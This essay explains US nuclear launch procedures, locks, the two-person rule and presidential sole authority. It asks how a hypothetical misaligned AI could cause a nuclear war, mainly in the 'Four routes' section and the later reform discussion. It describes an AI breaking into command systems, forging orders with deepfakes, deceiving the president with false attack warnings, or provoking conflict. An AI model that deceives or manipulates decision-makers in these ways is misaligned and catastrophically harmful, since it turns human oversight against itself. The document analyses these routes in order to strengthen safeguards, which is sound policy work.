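# Nuclear launch procedures and the risk of AI-induced nuclear war

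## How a launch order is given, and where an AI could intervene

A nuclear launch procedure is the series of steps a state follows to turn a decision to use nuclear weapons into a launch. In the United States, it begins with satellites that watch for missiles, passes through a conference call between the president and a few advisers, and ends with officers in missile bunkers, submarines and aircraft who check a coded message and act on it. The people, procedures, sensors and links that do this work are together called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that NC3 includes about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

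Most launch procedures date from the Cold War, when planners worried about a Soviet surprise attack, an accident, or a launch the president had not ordered. An AI that set out to cause a nuclear war would be a different danger, and it might not have to control a weapon to do so. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely "even if it never exerts direct control over nuclear weapons". Whether that is right depends on the details of the procedure, so this section follows one order from beginning to end.

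### One order, from warning to launch

Outsiders can follow the American procedure fairly closely. The Department of Defense publishes an outline, and Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, adds detail with help from General Robert Kehler, a former head of the nuclear forces, and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official. She uses the scholar Peter Feaver's distinction between cases where the military wakes up the president because missiles seem to be on their way and cases where the president wakes up the military because he wants to use nuclear weapons himself. Planners built the system mainly for the first case.

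Suppose a country launches missiles at the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to three places: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, officers there look for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, and confirm by voice with the sensor sites what the automated displays show. The assessment that follows is partly a human judgement, which the NORAD commander makes for attacks on North America. But Knight-Boyle estimates that radar would first detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after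 launch, and a president might decide before then.

If the warning looks credible, the duty officers open an emergency conference and bring in steadily more senior people. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably bring in the president immediately. Some people with experience of the system say he could be reached by something as informal as a call to his mobile phone, whereas Kehler and Weaver describe a fixed route through the White House Military Office, which puts him on a secure channel. This difference matters for the risk of impersonation. The secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the president's chief military adviser) and the STRATCOM commander would normally join, but in an emergency any of them might be unreachable.

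Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the Pentagon command centre convenes a more formal "decision conference". The Congressional Research Service reports that General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the chain of communication, not the chain of command. He said he would help authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed". He could not veto it. The president has sole authority to order a launch, and some analysts think he would have less than ten minutes to decide.

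A military aide who is always near the president carries the briefcase known as the "football". It holds communications equipment and a book of strike options that planners have prepared and lawyers have reviewed. The book was much thicker until Jimmy Carter complained that nobody could use it in a hurry. The president may choose an option from the book, ask STRATCOM to draw up a new one if there is time, or wait to see whether the missiles land.

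To give a launch order, the president must prove his identity with a code on a plastic card called the "biscuit". Contrary to popular belief, the code does not launch any weapons. It also does not show whether what the president believes is true.

The command centre then turns the order into an emergency action message, which is coded and authenticated for sending to US forces. The message is reportedly only about 150 characters long and contains the strike plan, the launch time, the authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Staff could send it within a minute of the president's order. Launch crews take sealed codes from a safe and compare them with those in the message. Safeguards at this end include the two-person rule (at least two qualified people must be present, each able to detect a wrong act by the other) and, on some weapons, the permissive action link (PAL), a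 device that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles could launch after about fifteen, and nobody can recall either kind once launched.

When the president contacts the military first, the order passes through the same steps, but there is no time limit. Kehler says he would have wanted an "entering argument", some crisis or conflict that explained why the president was asking about nuclear weapons. Without one, he says, the officers' duty is to ask for more information and, in the end, to refuse an illegal order. The procedure therefore allows time for questions, but the least time when missiles appear to be in the air.

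### Always and never

What insiders call the always/never rule shapes the whole launch process. Under the standard in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and must never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) applies the same rule to the command system as a whole and describes the rule's two halves as opposed to each other.

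The president's card is meant to stop anyone else from giving a launch order, but a president who has mislaid it will have trouble giving one himself. Bill Clinton reportedly went months without his codes, and after the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, the FBI recovered his from a hospital rubbish bin. Backup arrangements have the reverse problem. The Navy's E-6B aircraft can launch the land-based missiles if the crews on the ground are out of action. This makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but it also adds another place from which an unauthorized launch could come.

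Warhead designers also have to trade safety against reliability. American weapons contain "weaklinks", parts designed to fail early in a fire or crash so that the weapon is disabled before its safety switches give way. These parts might also fail when they shouldn't. Some safeguards of this kind reduce reliability very little, and they help to meet strict standards. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. Safeguards that depend on people reduce reliability more. Requiring a second official's consent would stop some wrongful launches, but it would also stop a rightful one if that official were dead or out of reach. Locks and signatures can't simply be added until everybody feels safe, because each one must work for a rightful launch to go ahead.

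Both halves of the always/never rule, however, depend on what the president has authorised. If someone deceives the president about an attack and he orders a launch in response, the launch satisfies the rule as long as the weapons work and hit their intended targets, because he authorised it.

### Unauthorised launch and misinformed order

That last case is a misinformed order, meaning a valid order that the lawful authority gives because of false information or manipulation. An unauthorised launch is one that the lawful authority did not order. An intruder who wants an unauthorised launch has to get past codes, locks, keys and crews, but someone who wants a misinformed order does not, since the president has the right codes and will use them.

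Knight-Boyle makes the same distinction in her assessment of the American system. She finds it strongly protected against accidental and unauthorised use, but protection against use through miscalculation or misunderstanding depends on whether people follow the procedure and the law, and whether they are willing to stand firm against the president. Her evidence is the public record and interviews with former insiders, which would not reveal classified weaknesses, so the first finding deserves some caution. The second finding needs no secret information because it follows from what the codes are for.

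A cloned voice could lead to either an unauthorised launch or a misinformed order. The identity code is meant to prevent the first, in which the voice imitates the president and the command centre accepts the order. But if the voice imitates a general and persuades the president that missiles are coming, the code will not stop the resulting order, because the real president is giving it.

Much of the official reassurance about AI is a promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a system cannot act until a person selects and authorises the act. The US government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such promises, if governments keep them, rule out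 a machine that launches by itself, but they do not prevent a president from ordering a launch after being deceived.

### Four routes for a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. This section assumes, for the sake of argument, that one exists and wants a nuclear war, meaning that it picks whatever actions make war more likely, whether or not it has any inner experience. This is a large assumption. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by a RAND scientist, calls the AI that goes rogue and wipes out humanity a science-fiction cliché, but also reports that AI researchers in surveys regard human extinction as a plausible outcome of AI development. The assumption lets us ask how launch procedures would deal with such a system without first settling how likely it is.

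An AI would probably intervene from outside the launch system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. But General Anthony Cotton said, while he was head of STRATCOM, that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions, and Shanahan thought AI was all but certain to enter the neighbouring systems for intelligence and conventional war.

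An AI could intervene in four broad ways: it could break into the command systems, forge or corrupt messages, influence people inside the chain of command, or provoke a war from outside. NTI's *Deep Fakes and Dead Hands* instead sorts the risks by where somebody might apply AI, and lists autonomous nuclear weapons, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), cybersecurity and disinformation. Sorting them by what the AI would have to reach is more useful when the AI has a purpose of its own.

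Breaking in means gaining access to the computers that run the sensors, the command centres or the weapons. Older equipment has been protected by its lack of an internet connection, and Knight-Boyle expects the exposure to grow as the Pentagon replaces it. The Congressional Budget Office puts the cost of maintaining and modernising NC3 at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034. An intruder that controlled a weapon would create a risk of an unauthorised launch, while one that controlled a sensor might produce only a false warning, which a person would still have to believe before it led to a launch.

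An AI that could not get into the machines might still imitate the people who use them, by forging a launch order or posing as somebody the president or the command centre trusts. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons* notes that impersonators have already used voice cloning against senior officials. Corrupting a genuine message is easier than forging one. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI could disrupt orders or sensor data, but the harm they describe is confusion and a slower response, which endangers the "always" half of the rule and would not be enough for an AI that wanted to start a war.

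AI could influence a launch decision through people, without access to any nuclear system. It would need only some way to reach those involved, such as the president, the advisers on the call and the analysts who brief them. If it succeeded, the resulting order would look ordinary and lawful. Shanahan writes that an adversary might use faked recordings of leaders making statements in a crisis, or disinformation that language models tailor to distort warning indicators, public feeling or even internal military communications. He adds that decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their understanding of events.

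Lastly, the AI could try to provoke a conflict between states instead of interfering with the launch procedure. Cortino and Murphy mention that a state could mistake an AI-enabled cyberattack on parts of its NC3 system for an attack on its forces, and could blame the wrong country. The nearest precedent is a campaign run by humans, the "dirty bomb" campaign of October 2022. Polina Sinovets argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation in it, and that it risked a war between NATO and Russia. No such war followed, so the case doesn't show that the method works, though it is evidence of a risk. This route is the hardest to classify as either an unauthorised launch or a misinformed order, because if the provocation succeeded, the president might be responding to real enemy missiles, and his advisers might have told him the truth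 about them.

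## Codes, locks and the two-person rule

"Use control" is the US government's term for the codes, locks and crew rules that guard against an unauthorised launch. Under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), these controls are meant to let an authorised user fire a weapon in good time and to stop anyone else from detonating one, or at least delay them. Each control checks an input, such as a number or the turn of a key, against the input expected for an authorised launch.

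### Permissive action links

The permissive action link (PAL), a lock for nuclear weapons, grew out of worry about American weapons in Europe. By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons at the bases of its NATO allies, and members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy went to inspect them at the end of that year. The law required Americans to keep custody of the weapons, but the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, later told General Lyman Lemnitzer that the members had felt this was only "technical custody". The committee advised the president to use electronic devices to improve control. According to the National Security Archive, officials feared "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". John F. Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way.

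In June 1962, Kennedy signed *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), a White House directive that committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon it had sent or would send to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it. He chose the broadest of five options that his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him a week earlier. The joint committee supported the locks, for which the government requested $23.3 million, but worried about fitting them to every weapon system before anyone had experience operating them. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme the highest national priority.

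Wiesner listed four things a lock might achieve, each technically harder than the one before. It could stop a psychotic individual, satisfy the legal and political requirements for American control, keep American or allied forces from using weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle, or make a weapon useless to a group or country that had seized it by force. Wiesner thought existing measures already met the first aim, at least in part, and that only a weapon that destroyed itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock could fully meet the last. All four aims concern use by somebody other than the president.

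The best equipment available at the time was an electromechanical lock that kept a bomb or warhead inoperable until it received a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take one, so for those Wiesner proposed a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Commanders at any level could hold the number. Wiesner noted that, if circumstances demanded it, they could release it to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would then be as ready to fire as it had been without the lock. His memo did not settle who would have the number, and therefore whom the locks would restrain.

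Modern PALs, which Britain does not use, work on the same principle. According to the Department of Defense, most contain a switch that accepts more than one code. Some also lock up after a limited number of wrong entries, so that nobody can try every combination. Certain weapons also have a system that detects tampering and automatically damages critical components, which is close to what Wiesner wanted.

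A PAL unlocks the weapon for anyone who enters the right code. It may not stop someone who lacks the code but has the weapon and plenty of time. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says only that PALs "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts. The Department of Energy keeps the length of the delay classified, and it still lists as a research goal any technology that would make unauthorised use impossible without remanufacturing the weapon. The lock therefore depends on guards arriving before the delay runs out. It is still a serious obstacle for a misaligned AI, which would need people to seize a weapon and keep hold of it.

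### Codes that arrive with the order

The long-range forces use a related arrangement called coded control, in which crews lack something they need to use their weapons until the order comes. Crews of land-based missiles need a launch code from outside their bunker, and submarine crews need an authorisation code. Bomber crews need a code for the pre-arming circuit, which readies their bombs and cruise missiles. All of these codes come in the emergency action message. According to the 1996 manual, crews of some systems also keep critical components in separate storage until that message arrives.

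If somebody poses as a general and convinces a missile crew that war has begun, the crew still can't launch as long as the code is held elsewhere. Coded control therefore gives some protection against deception as well as rebellion, unless the person deceived is the president.

Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force account of the launch process, that the National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the codes for the Minuteman III, the current land-based missile. U.S. Air Force safety rules forbid any individual, courier team or installation team to have simultaneous access to all the code information a launch requires. Crews and technicians replace the codes every year. Maintenance teams used to visit each silo to install them, but MilitarySpot reports that missile crews have now sent the new codes directly from their launch centres. As a result, fewer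 people handle the codes, but the yearly change now depends on secure transmission.

### The dispute over the zeros

According to the National Park Service, Bruce Blair was a launch officer in the early 1970s, responsible for 10 Minuteman missiles and, as a backup, for 40 more. He later claimed that the crews already had the unlock code in those years, and that it was 00000000.

Blair (2004) wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had installed the locks and then quietly set them all to zero. He said the command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock interfering with a real order. Crews following the launch checklist had to make sure that no digit other than zero had been dialled in. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, believed he had personally ensured that the missiles had working locks. When Blair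 told him about the zeros, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

The House Armed Services Committee eventually asked whether the military had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Pentagon flatly denied it.

Blair (2015) answered with Air Force documents. He quotes a June 1973 technical manual that required the eight code switches to "be set at 00000000" in normal conditions, and he says the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. The March 1978 manual has such a step. He also quotes Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a programme to remove the enabling code from the launch centres. New panels would let crews enable the missiles only after receiving an unlock code in an emergency action message.

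The official history, as Blair quotes it, acknowledges the launch centre's "independent launch capability", and until the change of 1977 the crew had the enabling code in the bunker. I therefore doubt it would help the Air Force much to reply that the zeros were a resting position and not strictly a code. Blair also accused the Air Force of violating the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive. The directive's terms did not apply to Minuteman, because they covered weapons for NATO commands and the Minuteman silos were in the United States.

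McNamara had been in charge of the safeguard, yet for some forty years he was wrong about how it worked. Outsiders who read today's handbooks know less than he did, so they could be wrong too.

### The two-person rule

Strategic Air Command changed the panels partly to let its officers sleep on duty. Blair explains that it wanted to save money with a smaller crew force, which meant more frequent shifts, and offered the crews naps in return. The two-person rule requires each officer to watch the other, which a sleeping officer cannot do. Moving the code out of the bunker compensated for relaxing the rule.

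Under the Air Force doctrine's definition of the two-person rule, both people must have passed the screening for nuclear work, know the task, and know the safety and security requirements that apply to it. In *Two-man rule*, Wellerstein (2018) quotes the Air Force's stated aim that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) also bars people from serving on a two-person team that could give access to a weapon if they have access to the secret information on how a weapon's protections might be bypassed.

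Designers built the two-person rule into the layout of Minuteman launch centres. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how a crew would check the message's authenticity, take two keys from a locked safe and turn them in unison. The switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both. The crew would have cast only one "vote", and the missiles needed a second from another launch centre or an airborne command post. When both votes come from the ground, at least four officers have to turn keys.

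These arrangements make it very hard for one disturbed, bribed or blackmailed officer to launch anything. They do much less when all the officers have the same reason to act. The second officer can detect a departure from the procedure, but both officers read the same message, and if it is authentic, the procedure is to turn the key.

The voting also prevents a single crew from stopping an authorised launch it doubts. As Wiese points out, several launch centres can override one that tries to block the launch.

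Crews have not always kept the rule. Blair says they had always slept on duty, even before they were allowed to. He also cites a list, released under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. Some were intentional violations of safety rules, but others were mechanical failures, so the total doesn't measure how often anyone came close to misusing a weapon.

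### Stronglinks and the safety criteria

The last controls are inside the warhead and are designed to guard against lightning and fire more than against people. A barrier that blocks electrical energy encloses the parts needed for a detonation, and it has gateways called stronglinks. A stronglink opens only when it receives one particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses, the "unique signal". Any other pattern locks it in the safe position.

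Modern requirements call for two independent stronglinks in each firing set. One opens to a signal of human intent, which a person must enter and the weapon cannot store. The other opens to a signal that the weapon is on the right path. Sensors can recognise, for instance, the predictable way a ballistic missile leaves and re-enters the atmosphere. The weapon often does store this second signal.

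*The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, describes the signal's purpose as "an unambiguous communication of intent to detonate" that normal conditions or an accident would be highly unlikely to imitate. A correct signal is therefore good evidence that somebody meant to enter it, but no evidence of their reasons. An officer acting on a false report of an attack intends the launch just as much as one acting on a true report. Keeping the pattern out of the weapon is still one obstacle for an AI, because an AI that somehow gained control of the electronics inside a warhead would not find the intent signal stored there.

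The official safety criteria limit the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million per accident in abnormal environments such as a crash or fire. If the weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. If 1,000 weapons each just met the one-in-a-billion limit, the chance of at least one premature detonation in normal conditions over all their lifetimes would be about one in a million.

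These figures concern accidental detonation, not the odds of a nuclear war by mistake. The first two apply only before the weapon receives its enabling signals, and the third concerns an explosion that starts in the wrong way. None of them covers deception, because once a crew has carried out a launch order, for good reasons or bad, the weapon receives its signals and should detonate. There is no comparable public figure for sabotage or theft, since the Department of Energy keeps the detailed use-control requirements in a classified attachment. The Department of Defense's own standards define "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it won't happen.

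### A genuine order and a justified one

On the public evidence, the controls against an unauthorised launch are strong. An intruder would need a code that isn't kept at the weapon, and several officers in different places to act on it. Most of this evidence comes from the organisations that run the weapons, and the Minuteman affair is a reason to treat it with some caution. Still, launching missiles by itself would be a hard way for an AI to start a nuclear war.

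These safeguards do not stop a launch order based on false information, because the order comes from the real president and the command centre sends real unlock codes with it. Both officers in each bunker find the message authentic, and the warhead receives the signal of human intent from people who do intend the launch. The Department of Defense's standard against deliberate launches exempts emergency war orders and anything directed by a "competent authority", which includes a president who has been deceived.

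Locks still help against an AI that works by deception. In Europe in 1960, deceiving an officer in charge of a weapon might have been enough to get it used, but today that officer would lack the code. Locks greatly reduce the number of people whom it would be enough to deceive, and for the same reason they make the president a far more valuable target.

The protection may also weaken once a war has started. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* says American command and control focuses on preventing unauthorised use before the president has authorised any, and argues that the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike. If so, the locks on other weapons might be less of an obstacle to an AI that had already got a misinformed president to order one small strike.

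Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, urges American planners to put more emphasis on avoiding "ill-informed or unwise employment", which he lists separately from assuring control and avoiding accidents. It is hard to see how a lock or any other device could prevent such use. A lock that opened only when sensors had confirmed an attack would sometimes block an order the president was entitled to give, and it would still open if the sensors gave a false alarm. The protection would have to come from people who can find out whether the president's information is true and can act if it isn't.

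## One person's authority to order a launch

The American president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. He needs no one else's consent, and nobody in the government can overrule a lawful order, even one based on a false report. Harry Truman claimed this power in August 1945 to keep his generals from dropping more atomic bombs. Defenders of sole authority now value it mainly because it allows a fast response to an attack.

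### How the decision became the president's

Truman did not issue the order to bomb Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, drafted it, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, authorized it. It told the air force to bomb one of four cities as soon as the weather permitted after about 3 August, and to drop more bombs when they were ready. Groves later called Truman's role "one of noninterference", as Knight-Boyle recounts.

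On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves told Marshall that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall wrote back by hand that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". Japan's offer to surrender that morning was probably part of the reason. Truman also told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

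The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then transferred the bombs from the army to a civilian commission, whose members the president appointed. Only the president could direct the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. Since the bombs had no locks, whoever held one could detonate it. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the defense secretary, James Forrestal, wanted the military to have custody. Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb. Two months later the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of a paper called NSC-30. It left the decision on using atomic weapons in war to the president, "when he considers such decision to be required", and the president still makes that decision today.

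For a few years before this, under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain each needed the other's consent to use atomic weapons against anyone else. The agreement lapsed with the 1946 act. In 1950, after Truman said publicly that using the bomb in Korea was under "active consideration", the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked for a written promise of consultation. Truman would say only that he wished to keep Attlee informed. Later agreements with Britain and NATO promised consultation, but with conditions such as "if time permits".

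Under the Quebec Agreement, the United States needed Britain's consent to use nuclear weapons, so anyone who wanted to trick it into a nuclear strike would have had to convince both governments. Since then, presidents have refused to let their decision depend on an ally's. John F. Kennedy remarked in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have the decision, but that "history had given him this power."

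### Pre-delegation and its end

Dwight Eisenhower loosened the rule during the 1950s through pre-delegation, which gave subordinates advance permission to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. The United States had almost no early warning at the time and no efficient way to send a nuclear order, so Eisenhower worried that a commander under attack might be unable to reach him. In April 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they could not contact the president or had no time to do so.

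Kennedy kept these instructions, although his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him in January 1961 that under them a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

Some standing orders left even less to judgement. From 1957 to 1968, orders code-named Furtherance called for a "full nuclear response" if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The response would target both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked. In October 1968 every adviser at a meeting with Lyndon Johnson recommended changing the orders, and he told commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

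Later presidents gradually withdrew the remaining permissions. Until 1992, the commander of NORAD kept a narrow permission to use low-yield weapons in defence of the United States and Canada. Submarine crews had no such permission, but until 1997 they still had the technical means to launch after losing contact with the national leadership. Kehler, the former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications had also made the permissions less necessary.

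Pre-delegation would have helped a misaligned AI a great deal. Under Eisenhower's instructions, the AI would only have had to convince one of several commanders that a major attack had begun and that nobody could reach the president. The commander would then have had the authority to launch, and the president would have had no chance to doubt the report. Much about these policies is still classified, so outsiders can't confirm that every such permission has ended.

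### What the president's advisers can do

A president considering a launch today can choose from strike options that other people spent years planning. An officer, usually a major or a naval lieutenant commander, carries them in the "black book" inside the football. A former military aide to Bill Clinton compared the list of options to a "Denny's breakfast menu". Each president either keeps his predecessor's guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails or issues his own. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn that guidance into more detailed instructions, and military planners then choose targets and assign weapons to them.

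All these people judge the options before a crisis, so they can't judge whether the crisis that later leads a president to open the book is real. The list of options is also growing. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate in September 2026 that the department was increasing the "options available to the President", according to testimony published in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026). More options may help a president avoid a massive strike when a small one would be enough. They could also help someone persuade him to order a first nuclear strike, since a small one is easier to defend as proportionate.

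During the decision conference, the advisers can describe the apparent attack, explain the options, object that one of them is illegal, suggest another, and urge the president to wait. The Congressional Research Service expects questions about an order's legality to lead to more consultation and perhaps a changed order, rather than a refusal to carry it out. An adviser who spots a deception can therefore help prevent a mistaken launch by telling the president about it.

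But the president has no legal duty to ask for the advisers' opinion, and he may order a launch even if everyone on the call objects. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system is "not designed to debate the decision."

The code on the president's card, the "biscuit", confirms only his identity. A machine at the National Security Agency generates it at random each day, so it would be the same if he were drunk, panicking or repeating something a forger had told him. The officers have to judge everything else from what they know and what he tells them.

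### Who wakes whom

How much they know depends on how the conversation began. Peter Feaver distinguishes between the military waking the president and the president waking the military, and a deceiver would face a quite different task in each case.

When the military wakes the president, officers have already judged the warning credible enough to disturb him. They also believe an attack may be under way, and in many cases his belief came from them. With missiles apparently minutes from landing, they have little reason to ask why he wants to launch.

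When the president contacts the military first, the officers don't know why he is calling. Feaver told a Senate hearing in 2017 that the president would need "lots of people cooperating with him", and that their questions would slow him down. Kehler says he would first have asked his own operations centre why the president was calling him about nuclear weapons.

People usually discuss this friction as a protection against an unstable president, but it should also protect against an AI that has deceived only the president. Suppose a forged intelligence report convinces him, in peacetime, that an enemy is about to attack. He calls the command centre, where the officers see no sign of an attack and ask what he knows. To answer, he has to share the report with people who can check it. He would probably do so willingly, since he believes it, whereas a president who had simply lost his temper might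 be far less willing to explain himself.

Much of this protection disappears in a war, because the "entering argument" that Kehler would have looked for would already exist. Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that he wasn't very worried about a president going mad on an ordinary day, but that there was little protection against one who was erratic in a war.

The law also allows more in wartime. In Weaver's example, a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million American ones could count as proportionate. The president would have to show a lawyer that the strike would have that effect. If a fabricated report convinced both the president and the lawyers that an enemy was about to destroy American cities, it would provide the motive for the strike and most of the legal case for it.

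The American war with Iran in 2026 shows how quickly an entering argument can appear. On 7 April, Donald Trump said that "a whole civilization will die tonight", one of several threats listed in Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*. In mid-October he said "I wouldn't use nuclear", according to Political Wire's *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran* (2026). An officer called about nuclear weapons in such a year would still have questions about the particular strike, but would hardly be surprised that the president had raised the subject.

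### Schlesinger and Milley

Senior officials have twice tried to intervene in the launch process because they distrusted the president. In 1974 Richard Nixon's defense secretary, James Schlesinger, worried about Nixon's unstable behaviour and told military officials to seek approval from him or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, if Nixon gave a launch order. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers in the command system to call him if Trump gave a nuclear order. He also assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning to attack.

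Neither man had the legal power to delay an order. No law required the secretary of defense or the secretary of state to approve a launch, and Milley himself said that the chairman is outside the chain of command. Their subordinates had no duty to follow these instructions, and an officer who withheld a lawful order at Schlesinger's request would have risked severe punishment. Under military law, disobeying a lawful order carries up to five years' confinement in peacetime and a maximum penalty of death in wartime.

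If the officers had complied, a deceiver would have had to convince one more person under each arrangement. But Schlesinger and Milley acted because the president's behaviour had alarmed them for some time. A misinformed president may seem sound until he gives the order, so nobody would think to set up a check beforehand.

In April 2026 a former CIA officer, Larry Johnson, claimed on a podcast that General Dan Caine, the current chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reports that nobody has verified the story and that the White House called it false. A month later, Slovic and McDermott (2026) called on senior officials as well as Congress to act as a check in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*. Senator Ed Markey argued in 2017 against "trusting the generals to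 be a check on the President", and he has proposed a law instead.

### Proposals to add a second decision-maker

Most reformers want to restrain a reckless president. A reform would also help against a misaligned AI that works by deception if it added another person whom the AI had to convince.

**Congressional authorisation.** Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have introduced their Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act several times since 2017, most recently in January 2025. The bill would ban federal spending on a "first-use nuclear strike" unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. It clearly passes the test, because an AI that wanted the United States to strike first would have to win over majorities in both houses. Members of Congress can be fooled, especially if they rely on the same intelligence as the president, but they would debate for days or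 weeks while foreign governments and the press tried to find out whether the claims were true.

According to the text quoted in Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, the bill defines first use as any nuclear attack made without the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs "first confirming to the President that there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies. Even a retaliatory strike would therefore require both officials to confirm the initial strike.

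Taken literally, "has been" would also rule out a launch while the enemy's missiles were still in the air, unless Congress had authorised it. The president would have to wait for an explosion, which is much harder to fake than a warning of one. Congress probably wouldn't accept so strict a reading. The Congressional Research Service reports general agreement that a president under nuclear attack would have no time to seek approval from Congress or other officials. A real attack might also kill the secretary or the chairman before they could confirm anything.

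Knight-Boyle objects that the bill makes no allowance for a president who decides during a war that nuclear weapons are necessary, and that limiting the president's command of the armed forces in wartime could be unconstitutional. Sirota replies that the bill relies on Congress's power over spending, which presidents have found harder to dispute than its war powers.

**Certification by a second official.** In 2017, national security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the secretary of defense should certify that a launch order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal. Representative Scott Peters's Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025 would have the secretary of defense certify to Congress that the order is valid and legal before a first strike. Officials could certify an order much faster than Congress could vote. In peacetime or a conventional war, certification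 would add one or two people with the standing to ask what the president had heard and from whom.

However, Betts and Waxman's proposal does not apply "under conditions of enemy attack". Knight-Boyle points out that officials might argue over whether those conditions exist, which could confuse the chain of command and weaken deterrence. An AI that wanted a nuclear war could also avoid the extra officials by making it appear that an attack had begun, which is the deception most likely to produce a launch even without the exemption. The certificates, at best, address only part of the problem. An order can be valid even though the president's information is false, and the attorney general would have to rely on others for the facts that determine whether it is legal.

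**General two-person control.** A simpler proposal would require a second official's consent to every launch, including retaliation. This would add a check on launches ordered in response to a false attack. But if the second official were dead, out of reach, or disagreed with the president, the country might be unable to respond to a real attack, and an enemy might count on that. Knight-Boyle also doubts that the courts would let an unelected official veto the president's order. The secretary of defense, who is usually proposed as the second official, owes his job to the president and might not resist him.

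Even a strong-minded secretary would add little if he got his information in the same briefing as the president, because one false report could convince them both. Requiring a second person's consent helps most when that person has different evidence, or at least more time to examine the same evidence. Congress would have more time, and the British government, under the Quebec Agreement, might have had both more time and different evidence.

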